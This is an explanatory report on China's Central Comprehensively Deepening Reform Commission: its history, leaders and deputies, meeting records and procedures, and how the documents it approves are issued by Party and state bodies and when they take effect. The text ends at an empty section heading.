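# China's Central Comprehensively Deepening Reform Commission: who runs it and how its approvals become policy

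## What the Commission is and who leads it

The Central Comprehensively Deepening Reform Commission (中央全面深化改革委员会) is a Chinese Communist Party body that reviews reform documents before they are issued or carried out. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, chairs it. At its meetings, members discuss drafts prepared by ministries and Party departments on subjects as varied as rural land, hospital prices, football, internet governance and research ethics. Xinhua, the state news agency, then publishes an official report, which is usually the only public record of the meeting.

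Chinese state media have often translated the Commission's name as "central committee for deepening overall reform", but it is not the Party's Central Committee. It is also different from the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's economic planning agency.

### Party, government and the bodies between them

In China, the Party hierarchy stands above the government hierarchy. The Party holds a congress every five years, and between congresses its highest organ is the Central Committee. The current committee, the 20th, held only five plenums (full meetings) between October 2022 and October 2026. Xinhua's *中国共产党第二十届中央委员会第五次全体会议公报* (2026), the communiqué of the fifth, counts 162 full members and 117 alternates present. The committee's main power is to choose who leads between plenums. At its first plenum in 2022, it elected the Politburo, the Politburo's Standing Committee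 and the general secretary, according to a Party reference page, People's Daily's *中国共产党中央委员会全体会议*. The Politburo has about two dozen members and the Standing Committee has seven.

On the government side, the premier heads the State Council, China's cabinet, which oversees the ministries. The State Council and other state institutions each have a Party group, made up of their senior Party members, that answers to the Party leadership. In January 2026 the Standing Committee heard work reports from the Party groups of the State Council, the national legislature and the highest court, among others, and reported its findings to the Politburo, according to Xinhua's *CPC leadership holds meeting to review report on work of state institutions* (2026). The premier, Li Qiang, is also secretary of the State Council's Party group. On 30 October 2026, a day after the fifth plenum closed, he chaired a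 meeting of the group to study Xi's speech there, according to People's Daily's *李强主持召开国务院党组会议* (2026).

The Commission is one of what the Party calls the Central Committee's "decision-making, deliberative and coordinating" institutions, or coordinating bodies for short. Each covers a field that no single ministry can handle alone, such as finance and economics, national security, cyberspace or, in this case, reform. A coordinating body brings together the leaders responsible for different parts of the field and decides what the departments under them should do, though the departments still do most of the work.

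### Opinions and plans

Most documents the Commission passes are opinions or plans. An opinion (意见) is a Party or government document that sets goals and tasks for other bodies; English-language reports often translate the word as "guideline". A plan (方案) sets out steps, responsible bodies or the design of a new institution. The meeting of 29 August 2024 passed one of each, according to Xinhua's official report, *习近平主持召开中央全面深化改革委员会第六次会议强调*. A plenum that July had set more than 300 measures, and the plan divided the main ones among central Party and state departments. The opinion dealt with upgrading the country's free trade zones.

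Opinions and plans are not laws, regulations or rules, however senior the body that approves them. In China, the National People's Congress, the legislature, and its standing committee pass laws, the State Council adopts administrative regulations, and ministries issue rules within the limits of both. The Party and the bureaucracy enforce opinions and plans internally, since an official who neglects one answers to the superiors who decide on promotions and discipline. An agency cannot fine a company or a researcher on the basis of an opinion alone, even one that calls for tougher punishment, because China's Administrative Penalty Law allows only laws, regulations and formal rules to create penalties.

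### From Leading Group to Commission

The Commission began as a leading group, an older and looser form of coordinating body. In November 2013 the third plenum of the 18th Central Committee adopted a decision on "comprehensively deepening reform" and agreed to create a central group to steer the work. On 30 December 2013 the Politburo announced the formation of the Central Leading Group for Comprehensively Deepening Reform (the Leading Group), with Xi as its head. Until then the premier had largely been in charge of economic reform, and the South China Morning Post's headline the next day described Xi as "taking another role from premier".

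The Leading Group first met on the afternoon of 22 January 2014. According to *中央改革全面深化領導小組第1回会議* (田中, 2014), a Japanese summary of the official report, the group adopted its working rules, set up six special groups for different fields of reform, and divided the plenum's measures among the departments that would carry them out.

In March 2018 the Party's leaders turned the Leading Group into the Commission as part of a much wider reorganisation of Party and state institutions, which also turned the leading groups for cyberspace, finance and economics, and foreign affairs into commissions. *Committee preparing to deepen reform* (An, 2018), a China Daily report on the first meeting under the new name, quotes Xi as saying that the Party was strengthening its hold on reform because the tasks had become more complex and difficult.

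The new name changed the body's standing more than how it worked. The political scientist Alice Miller calls leading groups "informal" in *More Already on the Central Committee's Leading Small Groups*, and notes that a decade earlier Chinese media had mentioned them only rarely and in passing. A commission, by contrast, is a permanent part of the Party's structure. Xi's title changed from group leader (组长) to director (主任), the deputies' titles changed to match, and the numbering of meetings restarted at one. But the internal structure stayed the same. Xinhua reported that when the Commission first met under the 20th Central Committee, on 21 April 2023, it adopted working rules for itself, its special groups and its standing office. The Leading Group had the same layers in 2014.

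### The chair and the deputies

Xi has chaired the body throughout. The deputies have changed with each Central Committee.

| Period | Deputies | Main other post at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Leading Group, 18th Central Committee (from December 2013) | Li Keqiang | Premier |
| | Liu Yunshan | First-ranked secretary of the Party Secretariat |
| | Zhang Gaoli | Executive vice premier |
| Leading Group, 19th Central Committee (November 2017 to March 2018) | Not confirmed | |
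| Commission, 19th Central Committee (from March 2018) | Li Keqiang | Premier |
| | Wang Huning | First-ranked secretary of the Party Secretariat |
| | Han Zheng | Executive vice premier |
| Commission, 20th Central Committee (from April 2023) | Li Qiang | Premier |
| | Wang Huning | Chairman of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference |
| | Cai Qi | First-ranked secretary of the Party Secretariat |

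All the confirmed deputies sat on the Politburo Standing Committee when they held the post. The names of the first three became public in stages. The December 2013 announcement concerned Xi's position, and, as 田中 observed, the report of the January 2014 meeting made clear that Li Keqiang was a deputy.

The gap in the table covers about four months. The Leading Group met on 20 November 2017, a month after a Party congress had replaced much of the leadership, and Li Keqiang, Zhang Gaoli, Wang Yang and Wang Huning attended with Xi. *Xi sets steps for deepening overall reform* (An, 2017) calls the four "members", while Xinhua's *Xi calls for "unswervingly" pushing forward reform* (2017) calls them only "senior officials". Neither calls any of them a deputy. Xi was still head of the group when it met again in January 2018, according to CGTN's *China determined to remove institutional barriers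 through reform*. The November attendance looks like a handover. Zhang had already left the Standing Committee but remained vice premier until March, when Han Zheng took over as executive vice premier. Xinhua's report of the Commission's first meeting on 28 March, *Xi presides over 1st meeting of central committee for deepening overall reform* (2018), lists Han as a deputy.

Two of the three seats seem to come with particular jobs. The premier has always held one, which ties the Commission to the State Council and so to the ministries that draft and carry out most of what it passes. The head of the Secretariat, which handles the Central Committee's daily business, has held another since at least 2018, and Liu Yunshan held it before the 2017 congress. This seat links the Commission to the Party's own departments. Cai Qi strengthened that link in 2023 by also becoming director of the Central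 Committee's General Office, one of the offices that send out approved documents.

Under the 18th and 19th Central Committees, the third deputy seat belonged to the executive vice premier, so two of the three deputies came from the State Council. Under the 20th, only the premier does. Wang Huning stayed on as deputy after leaving the Secretariat to chair the Consultative Conference, an advisory body that gathers business people, academics, the minor parties and other groups outside the Party's core. Wang's role there gives the Commission a link to those groups, but Wang probably kept the seat for continuity, having also directed the Commission's standing office.

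The August 2024 report lists Li Qiang, Wang Huning and Cai Qi as deputies. All three were still on the Standing Committee in January 2026. *学习材料* (2026), a Party study packet from a Chinese university's 土地工程学院党委理论学习中心组, reprints a Xinhua report of 12 January that names them. Li was still premier at the end of October 2026. It is fairly safe to infer that all three were still deputies in December 2026.

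### The other members

The Party has not published a full list of the Commission's members under either the 19th or the 20th Central Committee. Outsiders know about the membership mostly from reports of who attended meetings. After the first meeting in January 2014, the Beijing News reported that 23 leaders, including Xi, had attended. The press took this as the membership, and ChinaFile carried the news under the title *China Reveals Members*. Later official reports give less detail. The August 2024 report names Xi and the three deputies, then ends with a stock sentence saying that the Commission's members attended and that responsible officials from the relevant central departments sat in.

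Chinese has separate verbs for attending a meeting as a member (出席) and sitting in without being one (列席). Non-members sit in when their department has business on the agenda. A minister who appears in television footage of a meeting may be there only because the minister's own draft is under review, so a membership list compiled from footage will tend to include people who aren't members.

A deputy's absence from a meeting report can also mislead, by suggesting that he has lost the post. In January 2019 China Daily named only Li Keqiang and Wang Huning as deputies attending. Han Zheng had been a deputy in March 2018, and Xinhua's *习近平主持召开中央全面深化改革委员会第十一次会议* (2019) shows that he attended with the same title in November 2019. Reports of several consecutive meetings are therefore a reasonable guide to membership, and a better one than any single report.

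### Does the Commission outrank the State Council?

*CPC Futures* (2022), a volume edited by Frank Pieke and Bert Hofman, places the Commission in practice above both the State Council and the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency that used to lead on economic reform. It also notes that the Commission is a Party body with no formal authority to make law. The two claims are compatible, because the Commission can decide a policy that another body then puts into legal form. Scholars disagree about how much the Commission's lack of lawmaking authority matters.

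The premier runs the State Council but sits on the Commission as Xi's deputy, which suggests that the Commission does more than advise the cabinet. Stronger evidence comes from the November 2017 meeting, where, according to Xinhua, the Leading Group adopted a guideline under which the State Council would report on its management of state-owned assets to the standing committee of the National People's Congress. In that case, a Party body decided what the cabinet had to report to the legislature.

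In November 2020 the Commission approved a draft decision on strengthening supervision of the same assets, and the legislature's standing committee adopted it that December. The Commission could settle the decision's content but needed the standing committee to make it binding as law.

The word "outranks" raises a further problem. The State Council's Party group reports to the Politburo Standing Committee, which proves that the government answers to the Party's top leaders, but not that it answers to the Commission as an institution. Xi and the three deputies are four of the Standing Committee's seven members, so a Commission decision already has the support of most of the Standing Committee. It is hard to tell from outside how much of the Commission's authority comes from the institution and how much from the people who lead it. The Commission would probably carry a good deal less weight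 if a vice premier chaired it.

### The 2025 regulations on coordinating bodies

On 30 June 2025 the Politburo reviewed a set of regulations (条例) on the work of all the Central Committee's coordinating bodies, including the Commission. These are Party regulations, which govern Party organisations, rather than the administrative regulations that the State Council adopts under state law.

The official report, Xinhua's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting to review work regulations on decision-making, deliberation* (2025), is only a few paragraphs long. In it, the Politburo describes the coordinating bodies as a way to strengthen the Central Committee's "centralized and unified leadership" over major initiatives, and expects the regulations to standardise how the Party sets them up, what they are responsible for and how they operate. The Politburo says the bodies should concentrate on planning,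 discussing and overseeing major tasks, do thorough research and propose practical measures. They should exercise their coordinating role in full but "must avoid taking over others' functions or overstepping boundaries". The report mentions that the regulations would be issued but not whether the Party would publish the text, and the Party can issue regulations to officials without publishing them. Later commentary was based on Xinhua's summary.

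The phrase about overstepping attracted the most interest because Xi heads the Commission and several similar bodies, so a rule that keeps them within their limits could also constrain him. Bishop (2025), in *June Politburo meeting and study session*, a note in the newsletter Sinocism, expected some people to take the regulations as a sign that others were checking Xi's power, but was sceptical of that reading. Bishop read the report together with that of a Politburo study session on the same day, and thought it more likely that Xi had gained another mechanism for ensuring that officials fully implement his decisions.

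Chinascope's *Heated Discussions on CCP's New Central Decision-Making Body and Power Shift* collects several wilder theories that circulated online. In one, the regulations prepare for the return of retired leaders such as the former premier Wen Jiabao, on the model of the Central Advisory Commission, which gave Party elders a formal role between 1982 and 1992. In another, which the commentator Cai Shenkun posted on X and credited to an informant, a tiny new group will stand above the Politburo Standing Committee. Both theories depend on the regulations creating a new organ, but the official report mentions none and deals with a class of institutions that the Party had already been using for years. In a third interpretation, which is based on these existing commissions, Xi uses them to control the ministries directly and reduce the State Council to carrying out orders.

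Of the two serious readings, the official text better supports Bishop's. The stated purpose is to strengthen central leadership, and Xi presided over the meeting that reviewed the regulations. Still, the warning against taking over other bodies' functions gives a ministry or the State Council something to cite if a coordinating body starts to do their work. How useful this is depends on who decides when a body has overstepped, which the official report does not specify.

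## How a document reaches a numbered meeting

A document can take years to reach the Commission, and official reports show only the beginning, when a meeting adopts a list of priorities, and the end, when a meeting passes the finished text. The steps in between depend on the working rules for the Commission, its special groups and its standing office, the Reform Office. The Leading Group revised its 2014 rules in November 2017, and the Commission adopted new ones in March 2018 and again in April 2023. Official reports give the titles of the rules but not their contents, so outsiders cannot tell what changed between versions or who has to clear a draft before it goes on the agenda.

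The fullest reconstruction is Grünberg and Brussee's *Xi's Control Room*, published in September 2022 by MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China. They worked backwards from the documents the Commission had passed and from public evidence of its part in drafting them. In their account, the Commission sets priorities for the year and assigns each one to a set of ministries and Party departments. These agencies research and draft the document, and "appear to" report back regularly to the Commission or one of its special groups for guidance. They then submit the finished text to a meeting. Grünberg and Brussee are less certain about the reporting than about the first and last steps.

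### From the yearly list to a draft

The Leading Group adopted its first list of yearly work priorities (工作要点) on 28 February 2014, and usually adopted later lists in the December before the year they covered. In August 2014 it added a plan running to 2020 for the measures in the 2013 plenum's decision. Lower levels of government make their own lists. Henan province's reform commission issued 176 key tasks for 2021, and Dali County in Shaanxi published 24 items for 2020, some as vague as continuing to improve the business environment, according to Grünberg and Brussee's book chapter *The Central Commission for Deepening Reform as Policy Accelerator*.

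Mu Hong, who runs the Reform Office from day to day, described how work is assigned in the current round of reform in Study Times, the Central Party School's newspaper, on 7 January 2026. The measures from the July 2024 plenum have a deadline of 2029. Mu writes that the two General Offices issued the plan dividing them among departments, and that the Reform Office drew up an implementation plan and a master ledger. The ledger shows who is responsible for each measure, when the work is due and what form the result should take. If the ledger works as Mu describes, a lead ministry knows what kind of document it has to produce before it starts writing.

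The drafting is easiest to follow in the case of national parks. The 2013 decision called for a national park system, and the planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), took the lead. In 2015 the NDRC issued a pilot plan and began work on plans for individual parks. Grünberg and Brussee found that the NDRC reported to the Leading Group and received guidance during the drafting, while the special group for the economy and environment coordinated. The Leading Group passed pilot plans for a giant panda park and a tiger and leopard park in December 2016. It passed the overall plan for the system in July 2017, three years and eight months after the plenum. The same subject can therefore come before the Commission several times, and a reported approval may cover only a trial.

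Consultation is harder to see because Party opinions and plans are published in draft much less often than laws and ministry rules. The forestry administration did publish a draft master plan for the panda park in October 2019 and ask for comments. Ministries presumably also consult one another, since most of the finished documents give tasks to several departments, which would be unlikely to accept those tasks without seeing the draft.

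### The six special groups

The special groups cover the economy and environment, democracy and law, culture, social affairs, Party building, and discipline inspection. Each has its own office and a high-ranking director. Liu He, then a vice premier, directed the economy and environment group when Grünberg and Brussee wrote. Liu left the government in 2023, and the official report of the August 2024 meeting names none of the current directors.

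The groups have been unequal from the start. In the Leading Group's early years, the economy and environment group was responsible for 118 of 181 planned reforms and had 11 members, more than any other group, according to a German-language study by MERICS (2020). Its leaders then, Liu He and Xu Shaoshi, were also among the leaders of the NDRC. So when the NDRC reported on its national park plans, its own leaders ran the group coordinating the process.

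Putting the planning agency's leaders in charge of the group probably helped to get drafts finished, since they could settle disputes with other ministries on the spot. It also meant that the agency was partly supervising itself, which makes it harder to describe the Commission simply as a body through which Xi and other leaders supervise the ministries. Grünberg and Brussee add that the Commission relies on information from lower agencies, so its decisions will suffer if their reports are inaccurate. They consider it uncertain how much control the Commission actually has.

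There is good evidence that the groups follow up on reforms. Three reported on progress to a Leading Group meeting in February 2016, and all six reported on inspections in April 2017. It is less certain that every draft has to pass through a group. The national parks case shows that some do, but a politically simple or urgent document could plausibly go straight to the Reform Office.

### The Reform Office

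The Reform Office (中央改革办) is the Commission's permanent staff. It sits inside the Central Policy Research Office, which researches and drafts major documents and speeches for the Party's central leadership. Chinese press and local government reports have mentioned at least seven bureaus in the Reform Office. Four of them, for economics, rural affairs, culture and Party building, are bureaus of the research office working under a second name. The others handle secretarial work, coordination and inspections. Because of this overlap, some of the people who help write the leadership's speeches probably also read the ministries' drafts.

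What the office does with a draft is mostly a matter of inference. Grünberg and Brussee do not describe any vetting by it. The coordination bureau and the master ledger suggest that the office tracks deadlines, chases late drafts and advises on which texts are ready for a meeting. It very likely also sends some drafts back.

Mu Hong became a deputy director of the office in January 2014 and took charge of its daily work that December. Mu remained a deputy director of the NDRC until March 2023, which gave the planning agency another link to the Commission. Mu then became a vice chairman of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference. The byline of the January 2026 article still lists Mu as the office's deputy director in charge of daily work, a post English-language sources usually call executive deputy director.

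The evidence about the Reform Office's director is weaker, but Wang Huning probably still held the post in late 2026. He took it in January 2014, when he also headed the Policy Research Office. *The Party Commissions Behind Economy and Reform*, a June 2024 note from the consultancy Hutong Research, describes him as having "key roles" at the Commission. The plural is consistent with his being both a deputy chair and the office's director, but doesn't prove it. Wang gave up the Policy Research Office in 2020, and Tang Fangyu now heads it. But Wang kept the Reform Office after 2020, so a new head at one office does not imply a new head at the other.

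### Reading the official report of a meeting

The commission held its sixth meeting under the 20th Central Committee on 29 August 2024. It was the first since that July's plenum, as the consultancy Trivium China noted in *The CCCDR is back in business* (2024).

The headline of an official meeting report usually gives Xi's main instruction rather than the agenda. In August 2024 the headline was his instruction to officials to free their minds, seek truth from facts and put all their effort into organising the reform tasks. It didn't mention free trade zones, which were on the agenda. The opening paragraph lists Xi and the deputies who attended, but not the ministries that wrote the drafts.

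The titles of the documents come next, after the phrase "reviewed and approved" (审议通过). According to Mu, the August 2024 meeting passed a document on trials to extend farmers' land contracts by 30 years, along with the plan for the plenum's measures and the opinion on free trade zones. Later retellings often shorten the list. Zhejiang Daily (2024), a provincial Party newspaper, names three documents from the meeting of 11 June 2024 and ends the list with 等, which can mean "and others" or simply mark the end of a complete list. One of the three is a single document, although its title in the usual English translation begins "Several Opinions".

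After the titles, the report has a few sentences on each subject, introduced by phrases such as "Xi stressed" or "the meeting pointed out". Until the documents are issued, these sentences are often all the public knows of their contents. On land contracts, the principle was "broad stability, small adjustments", which Mu explains as ensuring that the great majority of households keep the land they have. A farmer could learn from this that a general redistribution was unlikely, but not how a village should handle a particular dispute.

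These sentences also reach officials who have no direct part in the reforms. Grünberg and Brussee describe study sessions at which agencies try to absorb the "spirit" of a policy from Xi's speech, and warn that such sessions can become a formality. Twelve days after the August meeting, the Party committee at Fujian's drug regulator included the official report in a packet of study materials, with the plenum's decision and a notice about Party discipline. A drug inspector seems to have little use for a policy on free trade zones, so the packet may be an example of the formality they warn about as well as the study they describe.

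The verbs also matter, because a meeting can hear (听取) or review (审议) a report without approving anything. On 23 February 2016, for instance, the Leading Group heard ten reports on how reforms were going, from bodies as different as the Ministry of Science and Technology and a county in Zhejiang.

In 2014 the Leading Group also reviewed some drafts without approving them. On 6 June it discussed a plan for fiscal reform and an opinion on household registration. According to the report, both were to be revised in light of the discussion and then submitted for approval under the normal procedures. The Politburo, a higher body, adopted both on 30 June. At the 6 June meeting the group also "reviewed and approved" three documents about the courts, which apparently needed no further approval on the Party's side.

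The wording about revision seems to disappear from the reports after December 2014. Perhaps the group had gained the authority to finalize drafts itself, or perhaps the Reform Office, by then nearly a year old, had got better at holding back drafts that weren't ready. The reports are compatible with either explanation.

### Meeting numbers and counts

The numbering restarts with each new Central Committee, and it also restarted when the name changed in March 2018. There have therefore been four "first meetings" (January 2014, November 2017, March 2018 and April 2023) and three "sixth meetings" (October 2014, January 2019 and August 2024). Headlines usually leave out which Central Committee a meeting belongs to, so its date identifies it more reliably than its number.

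| Series | Period | Meetings | Running total | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading Group, 18th Central Committee | January 2014 to August 2017 | 38 | 38 | 5 weeks |
| Leading Group, 19th Central Committee | November 2017 to January 2018 | 2 | 40 | 9 weeks |
| Commission, 19th Central Committee | March 2018 to September 2022 | 27 | 67 | 9 weeks |
| Commission, 20th Central Committee, reported at the time | April 2023 to August 2024 | 6 | 73 | 14 weeks |
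| Commission, 20th Central Committee, disclosed later | February 2025 | 1 | 74 | |

These figures agree with the official total. Zhejiang Daily counts 72 meetings and more than 600 approved documents up to June 2024, before the sixth meeting of the current series. Some lists reach only 71 meetings for the same period because they leave out the Leading Group's meeting of January 2018. Grünberg and Brussee count 66 meetings and 542 documents by September 2022, while the table gives 67 meetings. They may have left out the same meeting, or they may have stopped counting before the September 2022 meeting.

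They also say that the Commission met roughly every six to eight weeks, which is right only as an average for 2014 to 2022. The Leading Group met almost twice as often under the 18th Central Committee as the Commission did under the 19th.

### The slowdown since 2023

Official reports of the Commission's meetings stopped after 29 August 2024, and for about a year it appeared to have stopped meeting. In September 2025, the Central Committee's Institute of Party History and Literature said the Commission had met seven times since the 2022 Party congress, one more than was publicly known. Trivium China's *Top policymaking body goes underground* (2025) highlighted the figure and concluded that at least one meeting had been secret.

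Mu's article almost certainly identifies it. Mu mentions that in February 2025 Xi chaired a Commission meeting that passed an opinion on long-term care insurance, which pays for the care of people who can no longer look after themselves. Mu does not number the meeting, but adding it to the six reported meetings makes seven. The opinion became public only when the two General Offices issued it on 25 March 2026, according to Xinhua's *China to establish nationwide long-term care insurance system* (2026).

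The institute had also edited a second volume of Xi's speeches on reform, covering January 2019 to April 2025. A guide to its main contents by Xinhua (2025), published that August, lists extracts from speeches made between April 2023 and August 2024, the months of the first and last publicly reported meetings in the current series. It lists no speech from the February 2025 meeting, but another set of extracts runs to April 2025 and might include something from it. The omission is therefore only a hint that the Party was still keeping the meeting from the public.

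Trivium China suggests that the missing meetings probably dealt with sensitive matters such as economic security. Long-term care insurance, the one item known from February 2025, fits this explanation poorly, since China had been running public trials of it since 2016. Other agenda items may have been more sensitive, and the Party may have withheld the whole report because of them.

The February 2025 meeting is the only one that seems likely to have been secret. Trivium sees a longer pattern of secrecy because the institute counted 29 meetings between the 2017 and 2022 congresses, and Trivium knew of only 27. But the Commission held 27 meetings in that period, and the other two are very probably the Leading Group's meetings of November 2017 and January 2018, which state media reported at the time.

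Secrecy can't explain the slower pace, because the institute's total includes the hidden meeting. Trivium China notes that the Commission had met at least 15 times by the same point in the previous term, and takes the drop as a sign that the reform agenda itself has slowed. The comparison with 2014 also suggests a slowdown. The Leading Group met eight times that year, the calendar year after the 2013 plenum, while the Commission is known to have met only twice in the year after the 2024 plenum.

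Mu, by contrast, describes a steady flow of major measures since the 2024 plenum, including a law to promote private business and trials of the new land contracts across seven whole provinces. The article also lists ten areas for reform up to 2030, including laws and ethical standards for artificial intelligence. Mu runs the office responsible for this work and has every reason to present it as a success, though the article also warns against officials who only pretend to reform. Still, it shows how work can continue with few meetings. Once the August 2024 meeting had divided up the measures and the Reform Office had its ledger, departments could proceed with drafting without further instructions from the Commission. Mu also lists many reforms without saying which body approved them, so some may never have needed a numbered meeting.

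Some of the Commission's business may have moved to new central bodies created in a March 2023 reorganisation. These include the Central Financial Commission, which Hutong Research counts among the four Party commissions that drive policy on reform, economics and finance. The timing fits, since the gaps between meetings had already lengthened when the current series began in April 2023. The June 2025 regulations on coordinating bodies are an unlikely cause because they came two years after meetings had become less frequent, though their warning against taking over other bodies' functions might discourage meetings in future.

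The institute's count ends in September 2025 and Mu's article appeared in January 2026, so the seven meetings don't include any held later in 2026.

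## How to find out whether and by whom an approved document was issued

After a meeting passes a document, another authority usually has to issue it before outsiders can read it or rely on it. The procedure comes from regulations on official documents that have applied to Party and government organs at every level since 1 July 2012. The US Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC) has the full Chinese text on its website, under the title *Regulations Regarding Official Document Management Work by Party and Government Institutions*. The regulations are older than the Leading Group and contain nothing about the reform commission, so its place in the procedure is partly inferred.

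### From approval to a signed document

The general office of the issuing organ must check a draft before anyone signs it, and can return an unsuitable one with reasons or ask the drafters to revise it. Its staff look at whether there is good reason to issue the document, whether it fits the law and earlier documents, and whether the departments and regions it affects have agreed. Ministries therefore have to consult each other. If departments still disagree about something they share responsibility for, none of them may send instructions on it to lower levels.

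It isn't clear how much of this happens after the Commission's meeting. Most disputes are probably over by the time Xi chairs a discussion of the text, which would leave mainly wording to settle. But the regulations allow for changes even after the document is signed. Staff check it once more, and if it needs a substantive change, they must take it back to the person who signed it.

A leader of the issuing organ signs the document, and if it is important, the most senior leader must sign. A joint document needs a signature from every organ involved. Staff then register the document, decide who will receive it, number it and print it.

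A document number consists of an abbreviation for the issuer, the year and a serial number. The digital-government guidance is 国发〔2022〕14号, the State Council's document no. 14 of 2022. A joint document takes the lead organ's number. A follow-up guideline for securities firms cites the 2018 asset-management guidance as 银发〔2018〕106号. 银发 is the central bank's abbreviation, so the central bank must have led the four agencies that issued the 2018 guidance.

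The date on a document is the day a meeting passed it or the leader signed it. A joint document carries the date of the last signature. The issuer decides separately whether, when and how to publish a document. Classified documents must be declassified before publication.

### What the issuer's name tells a reader

| Issuer | Usual start of the number | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Central Committee and State Council together | 中发 | Party committees and governments at all levels |
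| The two General Offices together | 中办发 | Party committees and governments at all levels |
| State Council | 国发 | Ministries and local governments |
| General Office of the State Council | 国办发 | Ministries and local governments |
| One or more ministries | The lead ministry's own, such as 银发 | The ministries' local counterparts and the organisations they regulate |

The table runs roughly from highest to lowest rank. A document from the two General Offices ranks below one from the Central Committee and the State Council, but it reaches the same people because the offices write to lower levels on the authority of the bodies they serve. The standard announcement of such a document ends with an instruction to all regions and departments to carry it out, as with a 2016 opinion on government openness.

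Outsiders often attribute documents issued by the two General Offices to the Central Committee and the State Council themselves. The General Offices issued the 2021 opinion on homework and private tutoring, as Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to ease burden on young students* (2021) reported. The Australian Department of Education's *Double Reduction Plan reduces homework and off-campus tutoring for Chinese school students* names the Central Committee and the State Council as the issuers, which overstates the document's rank.

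The difference between documents issued by the General Offices and those issued by ministries matters more. A ministry may write to its counterparts in the provinces, but it may not give orders to a provincial government. If a matter needs the government's approval, the ministry must obtain it before issuing the document and mention it in the text. The asset-management guidance therefore includes the phrase 经国务院同意, "with the consent of the State Council", which appears in a bilingual copy from the Japanese bank SMBC. Another 2018 document from the People's Bank of China, *Improving Regulation of Systemically Important Financial Institutions*, cites approval from the Party side as well. A reader who checks only the issuer's name and skips the opening paragraph will underrate both documents.

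The Party and the government may issue a document jointly only when it concerns work for which both are responsible. The State Council issued the digital-government guidance alone, and the copy on the city of Guangde's website opens by addressing provincial governments, ministries and other State Council agencies. But the guidance's last chapter makes Party committees at every level responsible for leading the work. The address line is a good guide to who must act first, but local Party secretaries could hardly ignore the guidance just because it isn't addressed to their committees.

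### How long it takes

The intervals below run from the Commission's meeting to the day the text, or news of its issue, became public.

| Document | Meeting | Made public | Issuer | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asset-management guidance | 28 March 2018 | 27 April 2018 | Central bank and three other regulators | 30 |
| Guidance on AI and the real economy | 19 March 2019 | No public text known | Unknown | |
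| Homework and tutoring opinion | 21 May 2021 | 24 July 2021 | The two General Offices | 64 |
| Digital-government guidance | 19 April 2022 | 23 June 2022 | State Council | 65 |
| Data-institutions opinion | 22 June 2022 | 19 December 2022 | Central Committee and State Council | 180 |
| Private-economy opinion | 21 April 2023 | July 2023 | Central Committee and State Council | About 90 |
| Long-term care insurance opinion | February 2025 | 25 March 2026 | The two General Offices | About 400 |

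Government websites give the issue dates and issuers of the documents on tutoring, digital government and data. The issue date of the asset management document comes from commercial legal publications, including the database copy of the People's Bank of China's *Regulating the Asset Management Business of Financial Institutions* (2018).

Some of these intervals include time when the document was already complete. The State Council dated the digital-government guidance 6 June 2022, 48 days after the meeting, but Xinhua didn't announce it until 23 June. The data opinion (in English, *Constructing a Basic System for Data*, CCP Central Committee and State Council, 2022) is dated 2 December, 163 days after the meeting, and Xinhua released it 17 days later. A writer can therefore correctly give either the date on the document or the date of its release as the issue date.

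The asset-management guidance was probably issued quickly because much of the debate had already taken place in public. The central bank had released a draft in November 2017 (Chen, 2018, *Asset managers enter new era*, China Daily). The regulators also had a related document ready, on non-financial companies that buy stakes in banks and other financial institutions. The Commission had deliberated on that document too, and it came out on the same day as the guidance, according to Caixin's *Ending ‘Chaotic’ Investment in Financial Institutions to Bring Order to Industry* (2018).

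The data opinion needed more work before it could be issued, because it covered property rights, trading, income and governance for something that can be copied at almost no cost, and both the Party and the government had to agree to it. A Party congress in October 2022 may also have delayed it. Seven documents are too few to show that higher-ranking issuers take longer, and the slowest document in the table came from the General Offices.

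### The MERICS count

Grünberg and Brussee studied the Commission's output as a whole, using a MERICS database of policy documents. They found that more than 75% of the Commission's policy documents were policy guidance or long-term plans, and that the Central Committee and the State Council later issued over three quarters of those that were "publicly released".

That restriction matters because Grünberg and Brussee do not say how many of the 542 documents they counted became public. If 400 did, three quarters of them would be 300, or 55% of everything the Commission considered. If 300 did, the share would be about 42%. The unpublished documents also probably differ from the published ones, because the Party has more reason to withhold a text on discipline or security than one on parks. Some items were probably never meant to be issued, since a chart in Grünberg and Brussee's book chapter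 has a separate category for the Commission's internal work reports.

A second difficulty is who counts as the issuer. The chapter describes the 2017 national parks plan as a joint document of the Central Committee and the State Council, but its own reference list gives their two General Offices. If the rest of the database was coded the same way, "over three quarters" includes documents issued by the General Offices. The documents in the table above show how much this could change the result. Of the six with a known issuer, the Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued two. Including those from the General Offices makes four, and including the one the State Council issued alone makes five. These are prominent cases rather than a random sample, so they can't be used to correct the MERICS figure, but I would read it as the share issued by the top Party and government bodies or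 their offices.

### When an approved document takes effect

Grünberg and Brussee also write that a policy "is considered to come into effect" when the Commission passes it, and cite several ministerial notices as evidence. In the book chapter they add "unless specifically stated otherwise". They recognise that documents are often formally issued weeks or months later.

The claim does not hold for people and companies outside the bureaucracy. The tutoring opinion was released nine weeks after the meeting. It took effect that day, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *China Releases “Double Reduction” Policy in Education Sector* (2021). The asset-management guidance also took effect on release, and financial institutions then had until the end of 2020 to comply, according to the legal publisher Conventus Law (2018). A fund manager in early April 2018 knew that the Commission had approved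 the guidance and had probably read the November draft, but had no final text to follow.

The document regulations also support this reading. They give official force to documents that an organ has signed and issued, and they give a published copy the same force as the original if the issuer approved its publication. A draft that a meeting has passed but the issuer has not signed does not yet fit that description. The dates on the data and digital-government documents are also consistent with this reading. The regulations allow a document to carry the date of the meeting that passed it, but both documents are dated long after the Commission's meetings.

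Grünberg and Brussee's argument is stronger inside the bureaucracy. A ministry would be unwise to resist a policy that Xi had just approved, and can start preparing for it at once. Officials also cite the Commission's meetings as a reason to act. In September 2022 the General Office of the State Council issued a guide to building a national system for government data, and listed carrying out the "spirit" of the Commission's 17th meeting as one of the guide's purposes. But by then the General Office could also cite two numbered documents on the subject, so the guide is weak evidence that the meeting alone would have been enough.

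Issuing an opinion also does not make it law. The summary in Xinhua's *China unveils measures to build basic systems for data* (2022) describes a property system for data that the authorities would build gradually, with trials. Neither the Commission's approval in June 2022 nor the publication of the full text in December created a property right in data.

### Searching for the issued text

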